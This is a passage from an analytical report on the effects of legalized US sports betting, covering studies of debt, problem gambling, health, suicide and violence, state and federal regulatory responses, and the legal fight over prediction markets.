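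Jeremy Kudon, who heads the Sports Betting Alliance, a trade group for the large online sportsbooks, told CBS News that state-sponsored studies in Connecticut and Indiana found no rise in problem gambling after online betting began. The Washington Examiner reports that Connecticut's problem gambling rate is lower than before and partly credits the state's rules, which include a ban on credit card deposits. The findings from Connecticut, Indiana and New Jersey seem to contradict Maryland's.

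The surveys may not contradict the other evidence by much. With 3,600 people in each of two surveys and a starting rate of 4%, the standard error of the change is about 0.5 percentage points. Two such surveys could reliably detect an increase only if it were at least about 1.4 points, or about a third more people with a gambling problem. They can easily miss a 20% increase. By the same calculation, New Jersey's fall of 0.7 points could be due to chance.

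These null results make it unlikely that problem gambling doubled in those states, even though some of the hotline figures might suggest it did. They are evidence against large effects on the whole population, but they don't rule out the moderate effects that the credit data imply.

A state that launched online betting without measuring a baseline can't measure one later. It also can't substitute a neighboring state's figure, because researchers use several questionnaires with different cutoffs, so rates vary for reasons unrelated to gambling. The national council estimates that 1% of adults have a severe problem and another 2% to 3% have a milder one, well below the rates reported for Maryland and New Jersey.

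Massachusetts had monthly hotline counts going back to July 2020 and referrals by type of gambling, so it could identify the month when calls jumped. When the health department released its figures in May 2024, it said there was no evidence that the increase was a direct result of more problem gambling. But hotline data could not have shown whether more people had a gambling problem.

### Food, drinking and mental health

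Large national surveys on topics other than gambling provide a baseline because they were already running in every state before the apps launched. They rarely record who bets, so researchers can estimate only average effects across the whole population. They also cover dozens of outcomes.

*Wagering the Bread Money* (Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer, 2026) studies whether households had enough to eat in states that legalized betting between 2021 and 2023. It uses the Household Pulse Survey, which collected answers every two weeks. The researchers used observations without legal betting to predict what would have happened in those states without legalization, then compared the prediction with the actual answers.

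Food sufficiency fell by 2.1% among working-age adults without a college degree. Guo and colleagues convert this to a 10.5% drop among active bettors, which assumes that about a fifth of the group bets and that nobody else was affected. They estimate that legalization in nine states left 284,000 more households short of food. They found no sign that worse mental health or less work explained the result, so financial distress is the likely cause.

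The effect appeared each football season and lasted three to five months. A regulator who surveyed households once a year, in June, would have missed it.

Dasgupta and Ghimire (2026), in *Gambling and Substance Use*, studied drinking and smoking in 2016 to 2023 data from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a federal health survey of several hundred thousand adults a year. Using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, they found that online betting led young men who already binge drank to do so 0.46 more days a month, an increase of about 10% of the average. The increase appeared in men aged 25 to 34 but not in those aged 18 to 24, and it had not faded five years after launch.

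Almost all the other estimates were null. The share of young men who binge drink did not rise, and neither young women's drinking nor smoking in any group changed. Average drinks per day across all adults barely changed, and the estimate rules out an increase of more than about 6%. This conflicts with the 20% rise in alcohol consumption that Sports Law Expert reports from Taylor's team.

The binge-drinking measure averages only over people who binge drank in the past month. If a few occasional binge drinkers had stopped, the average would have gone up without anyone drinking more.

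Couture, Cross and Wu (2024) used the same health survey to study mental health. According to Dasgupta and Ghimire's summary, they found that legalization reduced the likelihood of poor mental health by 5.5 percentage points among men aged 18 to 24 and raised it by 3.8 points among men aged 30 to 34. The improvement among the younger men is hard to believe. Most states don't let people under 21 bet, and if 39% of these men used betting apps, as in the survey of men under 50, the apps would have had to prevent or end poor mental health in about 14% of their users. Humphreys and Ruseski (2024) used the same survey and found that access to betting worsened mental health on several measures. Guo and colleagues also used it and found no mental health effect that could explain their results.

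### False positives and self-report

Researchers who test many outcomes in many groups should expect opposite results from the same survey. Dasgupta and Ghimire's main tables cover ten outcomes for all adults, young men and young women, each under online betting and under legal betting of any kind. Of the 60 estimates from their preferred method, only one, for binge drinking, is statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about three.

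The binge-drinking estimate is 2.6 standard errors from zero. If betting had no effect on anything, 60 independent tests would produce at least one estimate at least that far from zero about 43% of the time. The tests overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide. A researcher who had chosen young men and online betting in advance would have run ten tests, which lowers the probability to about 9%.

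The finding is still worth taking seriously. Young men are the heaviest users of betting apps, and they often drink while watching games. Binge drinking followed similar trends in the two groups of states before the apps launched, and Dasgupta and Ghimire found a similar result using only data from before the pandemic. The finding is a good hypothesis to test on newer data, but a regulator should not yet act on it alone.

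Surveys are also prone to error because they rely on self-report. People understate how much they drink, and lying to hide the extent of one's gambling is a symptom of addiction. If the understatement stayed constant, it would mostly cancel out in a comparison over time. But if legalization made people less ashamed to admit that they bet, some of Maryland's increase would reflect greater candor. Surveys can't rule this out, but records of overdrafts and missed payments can, because they don't depend on what people admit.

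### The four lags in searches, calls and surveys

| Outcome | Onset lag | Recording lag | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| More searches for help | under 5 months | days | almost 6 years |
| More hotline calls | under a month | days | about a month for raw counts, years for estimates with control states |
| More disordered gambling in Maryland | under 20 months | until the next survey | about 15 months |
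| Less food sufficiency | probably the first football season | about 2 weeks | about 2.5 years |

The Maryland figures give only an upper limit on the onset lag. A resident who developed a gambling problem in the third month of legal betting could not appear in the data until the survey began in the eighteenth month. The state's first measurement of legal betting's effect on addiction came out in October 2025, nearly three years after the launch. Surveying every six months would have shortened the wait, but each survey would have needed thousands of respondents to detect anything.

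Raw hotline counts were the first evidence of possible harm to reach the public, and the hardest to interpret. In Massachusetts, they prompted the state to begin studying the wording of disclaimers in betting ads, because customers having trouble with the apps were calling the hotline and taking up its staff's time.

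## Medical records, violence and deaths

Doctors, police officers and coroners record the most serious harms that betting could cause, but they rarely record whether gambling was involved. These outcomes are also much rarer than missed payments, so they are even harder to detect in a statewide average.

### Gambling diagnoses in two groups of states

Epic, whose software many American hospitals use to keep patient records, has counted gambling diagnoses by state. In *Gambling Disorder Diagnoses Have Risen More Than 60%*, Bartelt, Cox and colleagues (2026) used the records of more than 197 million adults who had a medical visit between January 2018 and March 2026. For each quarter, they divided the number of patients with a gambling diagnosis by the number of patients seen. The rate rose by 61% in the states that have legalized sports betting and fell by 29% in the 11 states that have not.

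| Quarter | Legalizing states (per 100,000 patients) | Other states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 2.95 | 3.08 | −0.13 |
| Late 2018 | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 |
| Spring 2020 | 3.26 | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| Late 2022 | 2.96 | 1.94 | 1.02 |
| Early 2024 | 3.60 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| Early 2026 | 4.76 | 2.19 | 2.57 |

Diagnosis rates in the two groups of states first diverged in 2019 and early 2020, because diagnoses fell by about 30% in the states where betting stayed illegal. The rate in the legalizing states hardly changed until late 2023, then rose by more than 40% in a little over two years.

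Betting apps can't explain the early fall in states that didn't have them. Those states include California and Texas, so a change in how a few large health systems record gambling might have caused it. Whatever the cause, the fall inflates the estimated effect of legalization. The rate in the legalizing states rose by 1.8 per 100,000, but difference-in-differences would put the effect at 2.7 because it adds the fall in the other states to that rise.

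The later rise in diagnoses doesn't match the launch dates. New Jersey's apps opened in August 2018 and Ohio's in January 2023, so if the apps had caused the rise, New Jersey's rate should have started climbing years before Ohio's. Bartelt and colleagues report that rates rose roughly in parallel across the legalizing states, regardless of when each legalized. This suggests a cause that affected all of them at about the same time.

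They suggest prediction markets as one possibility. But those markets also operate in the 11 other states, where the rate in early 2026 was almost the same as two years earlier.

Another possibility is that doctors in the legalizing states became better at recognizing gambling problems. States usually pay for gambling services out of gambling taxes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *‘The next opioid epidemic’* (2026). Legalization can therefore fund more counselors and screening, which can raise diagnoses even if no more people are ill.

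The figures for young adults are some evidence that better recognition doesn't explain the whole rise. Among men aged 18 to 29, the average quarterly national rate rose from 2.9 per 100,000 in 2020 to 4.1 in 2021 and 6.7 in 2025. Among women of the same age, it was 0.8 in both 2020 and 2025. Better recognition should have raised both rates, unless doctors began asking young men in particular about gambling. But Bartelt and colleagues don't split these figures by state, so the rise could also come from online casinos, prediction markets or other gambling popular with young men.

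### How few cases doctors diagnose

Insurance claims show that doctors diagnose few of the people who have gambling problems. Komodo Health, a health data company, analyzed claims for Fierce Healthcare and found that gambling disorder diagnoses rose by 47% between 2016 and 2024, but only 5.85 of every 100,000 patients had one in 2024. State surveys find gambling problems in 1% to 6% of adults. Even if the rate is only 1%, doctors diagnosed about one case in 170.

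When doctors miss nearly every case of gambling disorder, a small change in how often they record it can look like a large rise in the disorder itself. Suppose 1% of patients have the disorder throughout, and doctors record it for 0.3% of them in a given quarter. The recorded rate is then 3.0 per 100,000 patients. If doctors start recording it for 0.48% of them, the rate rises to 4.8, which would account for the whole increase in Epic's figures even though the disorder has not become more common.

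Fierce Healthcare reports that only 15% of Americans say a primary care provider has ever asked about their gambling. In Komodo's data, nearly 70% of patients with a gambling diagnosis also had an anxiety disorder and 50% had major depression. Doctors screen for these conditions more often and may record them instead of a gambling problem. Mike Sciandra, who now runs the Nebraska Council on Problem Gambling, gambled for more than 20 years before he sought help, and believed he was bipolar. A person like him would appear in medical data decades after the harm began.

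The two datasets also show different trends. Epic's rate for all states together was only about 11% higher in 2024 than in 2018. Komodo's 47% increase is measured from two years earlier, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Epic's count also includes a billing code for gambling that falls short of a disorder, so it is broader than its title suggests.

### Three studies of suicide

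Two teams finished studies of suicide in June 2024 and reached different conclusions. Ozer, Greenwood and Gopal found in *Let it Ride!* that suicides rose in states that legalized online betting, especially among young, unmarried men with less education. Their abstract doesn't give the size of the increase. Taylor and colleagues found no increase. *Sports Betting Legalisation and Suicide Mortality* (2026), a conference paper from the University of Liverpool, found no overall change but large changes in opposite directions among younger and older men.

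| Study | Death records used | Policy studied | All suicides | Suicides among men, per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Let it Ride!* | probably to 2022 at the latest | online and retail betting separately | up with online betting | larger increase among young men |
| Taylor and colleagues | 2019 to 2022 | online betting | slightly down, could be chance | not estimated |
| *Sports Betting Legalisation and Suicide Mortality* | 2015 to 2023 | legal sports betting | no detectable change | up about 2 at ages 15–34, down about 2.4 at ages 35–54 |

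All three studies count every suicide, because death records don't show who gambled. Taylor and colleagues searched the suicide records of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the two diagnostic codes for gambling and found neither. Coroners don't usually see a dead person's betting account or bank statements.

Death records also arrive late, because coroners have to establish a cause of death and the CDC then has to compile the records from every state. When Taylor and colleagues finished their draft, the CDC had released no death records from after December 2022. Ohio's betting apps launched in January 2023, and suicides from that month were still missing from the data almost a year and a half later, so Taylor and colleagues had to leave Ohio out.

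### What the null result on suicide rules out

Taylor and colleagues estimate that suicides fell after online betting launched, by about 3% of the control states' average of 18 per 100,000 people a year. The standard error is about 4.6% of that average. An increase of more than about 6% is therefore unlikely, but the study could reliably detect only a rise of about 13% or more.

That is a very large rise for a product that most people don't use. Taylor and colleagues cite research from the Australian state of Victoria that linked 4% of suicides to gambling. If the same share applied in the United States and legalization doubled the number of gambling-related suicides, total suicides would rise by 4%. A study this precise would detect a rise of that size about one time in seven. Gambling-related suicides would have to more than quadruple for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the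 change. Taylor and colleagues warn against reading their result as a precise zero.

The records also ended too soon. Of the 13 states left in the suicide analysis, five, including New York, had had betting apps for a year or less by December 2022. If people kill themselves because of debts that take two years to become unbearable, the records from those states would not yet include these deaths.

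The Liverpool paper's finding on young men is compatible with this null result. Men aged 15 to 34 are about a seventh of the population, so 2 more deaths per 100,000 of them would add about 0.3 per 100,000 to the overall rate. Taylor and colleagues had almost no chance of detecting so small an increase. The studies do conflict on total suicides, where only Ozer's team found an increase.

### Why the results by age call for caution

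The evidence that legal betting raised suicides among young men is also evidence that it prevented slightly more deaths per 100,000 among middle-aged men than it caused among young men. The second effect is hard to believe. Goss and Mangrum found that overdue debt also rose among people aged 40 to 64, though less than among the young. The survey study by Couture, Cross and Wu found nearly the opposite age pattern for mental health.

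Chance alone probably doesn't explain both results. If *Sports Betting Legalisation and Suicide Mortality* tests three age groups of each sex, and the tests are independent, there is about a 3% probability that two or more would look significant by chance. Perhaps suicide rates were already moving differently by age in the states that legalized, for reasons such as the pandemic or drugs. That would bias both results and make the standard errors a poor measure of the real uncertainty.

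According to the abstract, the increase among young men was concentrated in states with more mental illness, stronger stigma around gambling, less awareness of support services, less commercial gambling beforehand and more fragile household finances. These are plausible risk factors, but dividing about 50 jurisdictions in five more ways makes false positives more likely.

The increase among young men is still worth testing on newer records, because two of the three studies found it and young men also had the clearest rise in overdue debt. If 39% of them use betting apps, as in the survey of men under 50, an increase of 2 per 100,000 among all young men means about 5 per 100,000 among users. A regulator could specify the test before the next records arrive.

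### Following gamblers instead of states

Studies that follow known gamblers avoid the dilution, but they can't easily show that gambling caused the deaths. *Suicide and Mortality in Individuals with Gambling Disorder and Matched Case controls* compared Swedish patients who had a gambling diagnosis between 2005 and 2019 with people of the same age, sex and municipality. Of the patients, 1.2% died by suicide, compared with 0.3% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as education and drug or alcohol problems, the link between gambling disorder and suicide was no longer statistically significant.

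Adjusting for alcohol and drug addiction gives a fairer estimate if addiction led people both to gamble and to kill themselves, but if people began drinking because of their gambling losses, the adjustment removes part of the harm that gambling did. The study included only 63 suicides, too few to settle the matter.

Researchers can use spending records to measure gambling without relying on a diagnosis. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Muggleton and others that used data from a large British bank. People who spent a larger share of their income on gambling were more likely to die early, from any cause, though this too is only a correlation.

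Britain's Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling companies, publishes the number of reports it receives about customers who died by suicide. It received 48 from August 2025 to March 2026. The Commission warns that the monthly numbers don't show when the deaths occurred. They also can't show whether gambling caused the deaths, but the reports identify cases to investigate before national death records are available.

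### Partner violence after upset losses

Economists had known since 2011 that more men attack their partners when the local football team loses a game it was expected to win. In *Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence* (2025), Arnesen and Matsuzawa tested whether legal betting makes this worse.

The study used police reports from 2,447 agencies in 40 states for 2011 to 2022, and matched each agency to the nearest National Football League stadium. It counted assaults and intimidation by men against female partners at home, between noon and midnight Eastern time on regular-season Sundays. An "upset loss" was a loss by a team favored by at least four points, which happened to each team about once a season.

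This design has an advantage over a plain comparison of states because a game's result is close to random once researchers account for the betting market's prediction. A state's reasons for legalizing can't affect whether its team loses on a given Sunday. But researchers still have to assume that nothing else made fans in the legalizing states react more strongly to losses at about the time of legalization.

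Where betting was illegal, an upset loss raised partner violence by an estimated 3%. Legal betting added about 10 percentage points to that increase. Police recorded about 0.42 incidents per 100,000 people on an average Sunday, so an extra 10% means about four more incidents that day in a state of 10 million. Before rounding, the 10-point estimate falls just short of 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Excluding 2020, when the pandemic disrupted crime reporting, raises the estimate to about 15 points and makes it significant.

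With legal betting apps, partner violence after an upset loss was about 18% higher, while retail betting made no clear difference. For legal betting of any kind, the increase was about 27% on Sundays just after typical paydays, with no clear increase on other Sundays. Arnesen and Matsuzawa take this as a sign that men became violent because they had lost money. The payday result fits that explanation well, but payday timing was only one of several ways they divided the games. The others were winning streaks, previous results against the spread and the size of the betting market.

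Violence on Sunday morning, before most games begin, should not depend on who loses in the afternoon, so it serves as a check on the main result. The estimate for the morning is an increase of about 8%. That could easily be chance, but it is nearly as large as the main result, and the study isn't precise enough to tell the two estimates apart, which makes the check less reassuring than it looks.

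### The charge of selective reporting

Walker and Evans accuse this study of selective reporting, according to Savickas's Blaze Media article. They say the study didn't mention that violence fell more when favorites won than it rose when favorites lost. Favorites usually win, so betting could in principle reduce violence overall.

The objection has some force because the 10 percentage points are a change in how much more violence followed an upset loss than an expected win. Betting could widen that gap by raising violence after losses or by lowering it after wins. Teams favored by at least four points lost about 27% of the time. If betting raised violence by 7.3% after their losses and lowered it by 2.7% after their wins, the gap would widen by 10 percentage points, but the average effect would be about zero (0.27 × 7.3 ≈ 0.73 × 2.7).

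Arnesen and Matsuzawa include expected wins in their equation but leave the estimates for them out of their main table. They report that violence rises by 8.5% to 9.6% when betting is legal, but they calculate this without the terms for expected wins. Readers therefore can't work out the total effect of betting on violence from the published results, though this doesn't show that the researchers meant to mislead.

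The narrower finding about violence after upset losses still stands, because calmer behavior by some men after wins does not protect women whose partners attack them after losses. But the study doesn't show that legal betting raised partner violence over a whole season, and a regulator should not cite it as evidence of that.

Annual crime totals would not reveal a 10% rise in violence on one Sunday a year. Such a rise adds roughly 0.03% to the yearly total, far less than any regulator could detect.

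### Other crimes on game days

In *The Impact of Legalized Sports Betting on Aggression*, Wang and Gong (2026) used 2017 to 2021 data from the same national police database to study assaults, thefts and property damage around professional football, basketball, baseball and hockey games. They compared crime from the start of each game until four hours after it ended with crime in the same hours the day before. They used difference-in-differences to compare states with and without legal betting.

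Crime on game days rose after legalization, especially for home games. *Legalized sports betting linked to a rise in violent crimes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the 1,641 games before the pandemic, unexpected home losses were associated with about 93% more assaults. Crime also rose in counties just across the border from states with legal betting. In the 772 games from July 2020 to December 2021, close scores and overtime mattered more than unexpected results, which Wang attributes to the stress of people watching a close game they had bet on.

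A rise in assaults is plausible, but a 93% rise is hard to believe. If the 3.1% of people who took up betting caused it, each of them would on average have added about 30 times as many assaults as an ordinary person commits in those hours. Even if 19% of people were betting, each would have added about five times as many. People also bet much less before the pandemic than they did later.

The 93% figure also conflicts with Arnesen and Matsuzawa's finding that legal betting made no difference to assaults on people other than partners after upset losses on football Sundays. Their estimate makes an extra increase of more than about 5% unlikely. The two studies cover different sports, years and places, and Wang and Gong's data may include very few unexpected losses in states with legal betting. Still, two studies of the same police data should not disagree by this much if the effect on assaults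 is large and general, so the smaller estimate is more credible.

### Lags in medical, police and death records

| Outcome | Onset lag | Recording lag | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| More gambling diagnoses among young men | unknown | often years, until a doctor asks | over 4 years |
| More suicides among young men, if real | soon after legalization | about 1 to 2 years | unclear while the studies disagree |
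| More partner violence after upset losses | hours after a loss | about a year | about a year |
| More assaults on game days, if real | under 2 years | about a year | over 4 years |

Epic's diagnosis data are available quickly once a doctor has made the diagnosis. Bartelt and colleagues published in June 2026 using records through the end of March. The diagnosis rate among young men had already risen in 2021, so the same count could have drawn attention to them more than four years earlier, though it could not have shown that betting caused the rise.

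Better monitoring would have helped less with the other outcomes. The violence study needed all 12 years of its data to produce a borderline result, so an earlier version would probably have found nothing significant. Arnesen and Matsuzawa had a draft by October 30, 2024, and their slides for a Minnesota Senate committee are dated ten weeks later, January 8, 2025, so the response lag for that finding began by then. The suicide research took much longer to get through peer review. In June 2026, two years after Ozer's team finished *Let it Ride!*, Costello College of Business was still describing the paper as forthcoming.

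## When states and Congress responded, and to what

The first working papers on bettors' finances came out in July 2024. By then Ohio had tightened its betting rules because bettors were threatening college basketball players. States and sports leagues have acted fairly quickly on threats to athletes and suspected match-fixing. Most measures that would stop people from betting more than they can afford were still bills in early 2026.

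### Ohio's ban on bets about college athletes

Ohio's betting apps launched in January 2023. The first scandal, threats against University of Dayton basketball players, came three weeks later, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio prohibits prop bets on individual college athletes due to harassment*. Governor Mike DeWine condemned the threats and sought changes to betting rules in the state's budget bill, according to his office. That year Ohio passed a first-of-its-kind law barring people who threaten athletes from betting in the state.

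DeWine also approached the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most college sports. On January 31, 2024, the NCAA asked Ohio's regulator to ban "prop bets" on individual college athletes. These are bets on one player's statistics, such as points scored.

The Ohio Casino Control Commission (2024) decided on the request in about three weeks. On February 2 it asked sportsbooks for comments and auditable figures on these bets. It approved the ban on February 23 and gave sportsbooks until March 1 to comply. The ban was fully in force a month after the NCAA's letter and 14 months after the apps opened.

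The NCAA had given six reasons. Five concerned athletes and the integrity of games: harassment, players' mental health, inside information, players betting on themselves and the fixing of single plays. The sixth concerned bettors, with the NCAA warning, citing an article in *Time* magazine, that quick, repeated bets on player statistics could contribute to addiction among college students. The commission's director, Matthew Schuler, put harassment "first and foremost" and wrote that it was reason enough on its own.

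The evidence was weaker than that in the studies discussed in earlier sections. It consisted mainly of news reports and a two-week NCAA survey of college compliance officials, in which more than 30 colleges in the top division reported that someone with a gambling interest had harassed their athletes. Nobody compared states with and without these bets, or estimated how much harassment a ban would prevent. Schuler concluded only that the bets "may be directly related" to harassment. But Ohio's rules required only "good cause", meaning that the ban would protect the integrity of betting or serve the public interest, so the regulator could act without a study that had a control group. That seems a reasonable standard for a low-cost restriction on a small part of the market.

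The episode also shows how quickly a regulator can get data from sportsbooks. Within three weeks the commission knew that Ohioans had staked $104.6 million in 2023 on bets the ban would cover, about 1.4% of all wagers in the state. It had asked only about types of bet, and could have learned far more about harm to bettors by also asking how many customers had sharply increased their deposits or how much the heaviest losers had lost.

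### Rules in force

| Where | Measure | Date | Time since online launch | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Betting ban for people who threaten athletes | 2023 | under a year | harassment |
| Ohio | Tax on sportsbook revenue doubled to 20% | 2023 | under a year | probably revenue |
| Virginia | Committee on preventing and treating problem gambling | 2023 | 2 to 3 years | harm to bettors |
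| Ohio | Ban on bets about individual college athletes | March 2024 | 14 months | harassment |
| Major League Baseball | $200 cap on bets about single pitches | November 2025 | over 7 years after New Jersey's launch | match-fixing |

By the commission's count, Ohio was the 25th state to ban or limit college player bets, out of 38 that then had some form of legal betting. Of the other 24, thirteen had banned them entirely, ten had banned bets on players at in-state colleges, and one allowed them only before games.

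The $200 cap on baseball pitch bets is a private agreement between the league and its authorized sportsbooks, so no legislature voted on it. Sasaki and colleagues recount that it followed the indictment of two Cleveland pitchers for allegedly manipulating pitches, and that DeWine helped broker it. The agreement also keeps these bets out of parlays. It makes fixing a pitch less profitable, but it does little for someone who is losing control of their betting, because a game has nearly 300 pitches and a bettor could in principle stake $200 on each.

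DeWine's reasons for raising taxes are harder to classify. Sasaki and colleagues list the increases among the reforms that followed officials' regrets about legalization. But in 2025 he proposed doubling the rate again, to 40%, to raise money for a fund to build sports facilities.

States that legalized late could write protections into their rules before legal betting apps launched. Vermont's 2023 law requires sportsbooks to let customers limit their own time and spending, and it set up a self-exclusion program that lets people ban themselves from every betting app in the state. Maine's 2023 rules forbid sportsbooks from advertising bonus offers in public. These rules were precautions, so they have no response lag. They came a year before the first studies of American bettors' finances.

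Self-control tools are now the most common protection for bettors. The American Gaming Association counts 29 states with requirements similar to Vermont's. In nearly all cases, customers must choose to use the tools.

### Bills to protect bettors

Stronger measures were still proposals in January 2026, when Sasaki and colleagues reviewed them:

| Where | Online launch | Proposal | Time since launch |
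|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | August 2018 | Ban on "micro-bets", live bets on the next play or pitch | 7 years 5 months |
| New York | January 2022 | Default betting limits, and bans on messages that solicit bets and on advertising bonuses | 4 years |
| Massachusetts | March 2023 | Affordability checks, advertising limits, and a ban on betting during games | 2 years 10 months |
| Congress | none | SAFE Bet Act, with national limits on deposits and marketing | 7 years 8 months after *Murphy* |

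Unlike Vermont's law, New York's proposal would start every customer with default limits set by the Gaming Commission, though anyone could opt out. The Massachusetts bill, called the Bettor Health Act, would also stop sportsbooks from paying employees based on how much they persuade customers to bet. Its sponsor, State Senator John Keenan, who had voted for legalization, said he "never thought it would become what it is."

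The SAFE Bet Act would prohibit credit card deposits, stop sportsbooks from accepting more than five deposits from a customer in 24 hours, and ban the use of AI to tailor offers to a customer's betting habits. It would also require an affordability check before a customer bets more than $1,000 in a day or $10,000 in a month.

Those thresholds are high. Someone who earns $3,000 a month could bet $9,900 a month without triggering a check. At the industry's average margin of 10%, they would lose about $990, a third of their income. The deposit limit might catch more people in trouble, because it applies to someone who keeps adding money after losing, whatever the amounts.

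In 2026, Congress worked mainly on other parts of the problem. A bipartisan bill announced in June, eight years after *Murphy*, would direct a federal agency to study the causes and long-term consequences of gambling disorder. This would be the first such federal study, according to *Bipartisan bill calls for first federal study on gambling disorder* (Dawson, 2026).

The Protect College Sports Act got further in Congress. In September the Senate voted 74 to 24 to end debate on it (Tupikova, 2026, *Senate Advances a College Sports Bill That Treats Event Contracts as Wagering*). But Saunders (2026) points out in *The Protect College Sports Act Is Headed for a Senate Vote* that the bill deals with betting through athlete eligibility rules and contains nothing on addiction.

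### How long each response took

| Problem | When it became public | Correction | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats against Dayton players | January 2023 | Ohio's ban, March 2024 | about 13 months |
| Charges of fixing pitches | November 2025 | Baseball's cap, November 2025 | under a month |
| Debts and lost savings among bettors | July 2024 | none of the bills above had passed by January 2026 | over 18 months |

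The comparison is a little unfair to lawmakers, because the link to betting is obvious in a threatening message from a losing bettor but not in a missed car payment. Estimates of financial harm also changed a great deal in those 18 months, so it was defensible to wait for a second team's results, at least before adopting expensive or irreversible measures.

Uncertainty doesn't explain why measures that would impose little burden, such as New York's ban on text-message solicitations, had not passed either. The public did not strongly favor leaving the rules unchanged. Pew Research Center surveys cited by Sasaki and colleagues found that the share of Americans who called legal sports betting bad for society rose from 34% in 2022 to 43% in 2025. Among men under 30, the heaviest users of the apps, it rose from 22% to 47%. In another poll, 63% supported a federal ban on sportsbook advertising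 during live games.

### Who found the harm and who used the findings

Academics found most of the financial harm, and economists at the New York Fed confirmed part of it. State-funded bodies counted hotline calls in Massachusetts and surveyed problem gambling in Maryland. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator that oversees lenders, also found that the share of credit card accounts paying cash-advance fees jumped in Kansas and Ohio when betting became legal. Card companies often treat a sportsbook deposit as a cash advance, with a minimum fee and interest from the first day.

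None of these findings led to the rules in the table of measures in force, most of which predate the findings. In February 2024, Ohio's commission cited the NCAA, whose survey was about athletes. It could not have cited a study of bettors' debts, because the first drafts appeared five months later. Baseball's cap came after the research on debt was public, but it was a response to a criminal case.

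The reason may be partly procedural. Ohio law already let a sport's governing body ask the regulator to restrict bets on its own competitions, so the NCAA knew whom to ask. Sportsbooks had ten days to object. The commission relied heavily on the NCAA being "in the best position" to judge threats to its athletes. People who fall behind on their debts have no comparable organization to make such a request for them.

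The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could see the card fees but does not license sportsbooks. The agencies that license them rarely look at debt, and health departments count calls for help but can't change how an app works. A finding can pass between these agencies for years without reaching one that has the power to act on it.

### Tax income and the cost of each rule

States and local governments collected $3.57 billion in tax from sports betting in 2024, about a quarter of sportsbooks' revenue, according to Stanford IFDM's policy brief *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026). Most states reserve only 1% to 3% of this tax for problem gambling.

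Ohio's figures illustrate how much easier it is for a state to pass a rule that costs it little tax revenue. The commission estimated that the banned college bets brought in about $2.5 million in tax in 2023. At the same 20% rate, all sports betting in the state would have brought in about $187 million, so the ban put about 1.3% of the tax at risk. Schuler expected the loss to be smaller, because many customers would bet on something else.

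A ban on parlays would put far more tax revenue at risk. In the few states that publish separate figures, parlays produce 60% to 75% of sportsbooks' revenue. If Ohio is similar, its parlays bring in $112 million to $141 million a year in tax, at least 45 times as much as the college bets. Affordability checks would also be expensive for states, because a very small group of heavy bettors produces much of the revenue. So most of the rules that could prevent the most financial harm are also the ones that would cost states the most. This doesn't prove that concern for tax income blocked those rules, but that explanation fits the record better than a general reluctance to regulate.

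States that worry about betting also keep looking for more gambling revenue. In July 2026, the Massachusetts House voted to legalize historical horse racing, which is betting on races that have already taken place (Mamudi, 2026, *Massachusetts House approves Historical Horse Racing*). In Ohio, Governor DeWine now says of legalizing sports betting, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't do it." His elected successor, Amy Acton, has called online gambling a possible source of revenue, and two bills on the subject were stalled in committee when she was elected (Thompson, 2026, *Ohio governor-elect Acton backs iGaming revenue*).

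The effect of industry lobbying is harder to assess. Eight sportsbooks sent comments to Ohio's commission, mostly against the ban, but the ban went through. DraftKings and FanDuel also lost in Nebraska, despite their spending there. But these fights were public, and when a bill dies in committee, outsiders cannot tell whether lobbyists objected or nobody cared about it. Sportsbooks also have allies in broadcasters, who would lose income from an advertising ban. Sportsbooks spent $1.2 billion on advertising in 2024, much of it during games.

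### Prediction markets

State rules cover a shrinking part of the market. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket may look much like a sportsbook to a customer who wants to bet on a team. Kalshi maintains that its contracts are "swaps", a kind of financial derivative, which would put them under the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and outside state gambling law.

Prediction markets have grown much faster than regulators have responded. Sports produce 89% of Kalshi's fee revenue, according to Stanford IFDM. Kalshi and Polymarket traded $61 billion in contracts of all kinds from January to April 2026, more than in all of 2025. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) quotes CFTC figures of about $6 billion in sports contracts across 1.55 million accounts in December 2025. Licensed sportsbooks took about $14 billion in bets in an average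 month that year. The two totals are calculated differently, so their ratio is only a rough guide to relative size.

DraftKings and FanDuel have opened prediction markets in states without legal sports betting. The companies can therefore have customers in a state that never licensed a sportsbook, without the tax, limits or self-exclusion lists that come with licensing.

The courts disagree about who is in charge. Stempel (2026), in *US appeals court rules against Kalshi, says states can regulate prediction markets*, reports three appeals court decisions from 2026:

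- **April:** the Third Circuit ruled that New Jersey's gambling laws don't apply to Kalshi's contracts.
- **August:** the Ninth Circuit ruled that Nevada's laws do apply.
- **September:** the Sixth Circuit ruled that Ohio and Tennessee can enforce theirs.

In the September ruling, Judge Julia Smith Gibbons doubted that pricing the number of corner kicks in a soccer game serves the federal law's purposes of helping people manage risk and learn prices. A week later, Ohio's commission sent legal threats to ten companies, according to *Ohio cracks down on prediction markets as they flood elections with cash* (Zuckerman, 2026). *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Ohio also led 38 other states and the District of Columbia in asking the Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's case.

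The federal government has opposed state efforts to regulate prediction markets. In October the CFTC proposed rules establishing its "exclusive jurisdiction" over these markets, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. Later that month it sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counts three petitions pending at the Supreme Court and expects the Court to take up the question.

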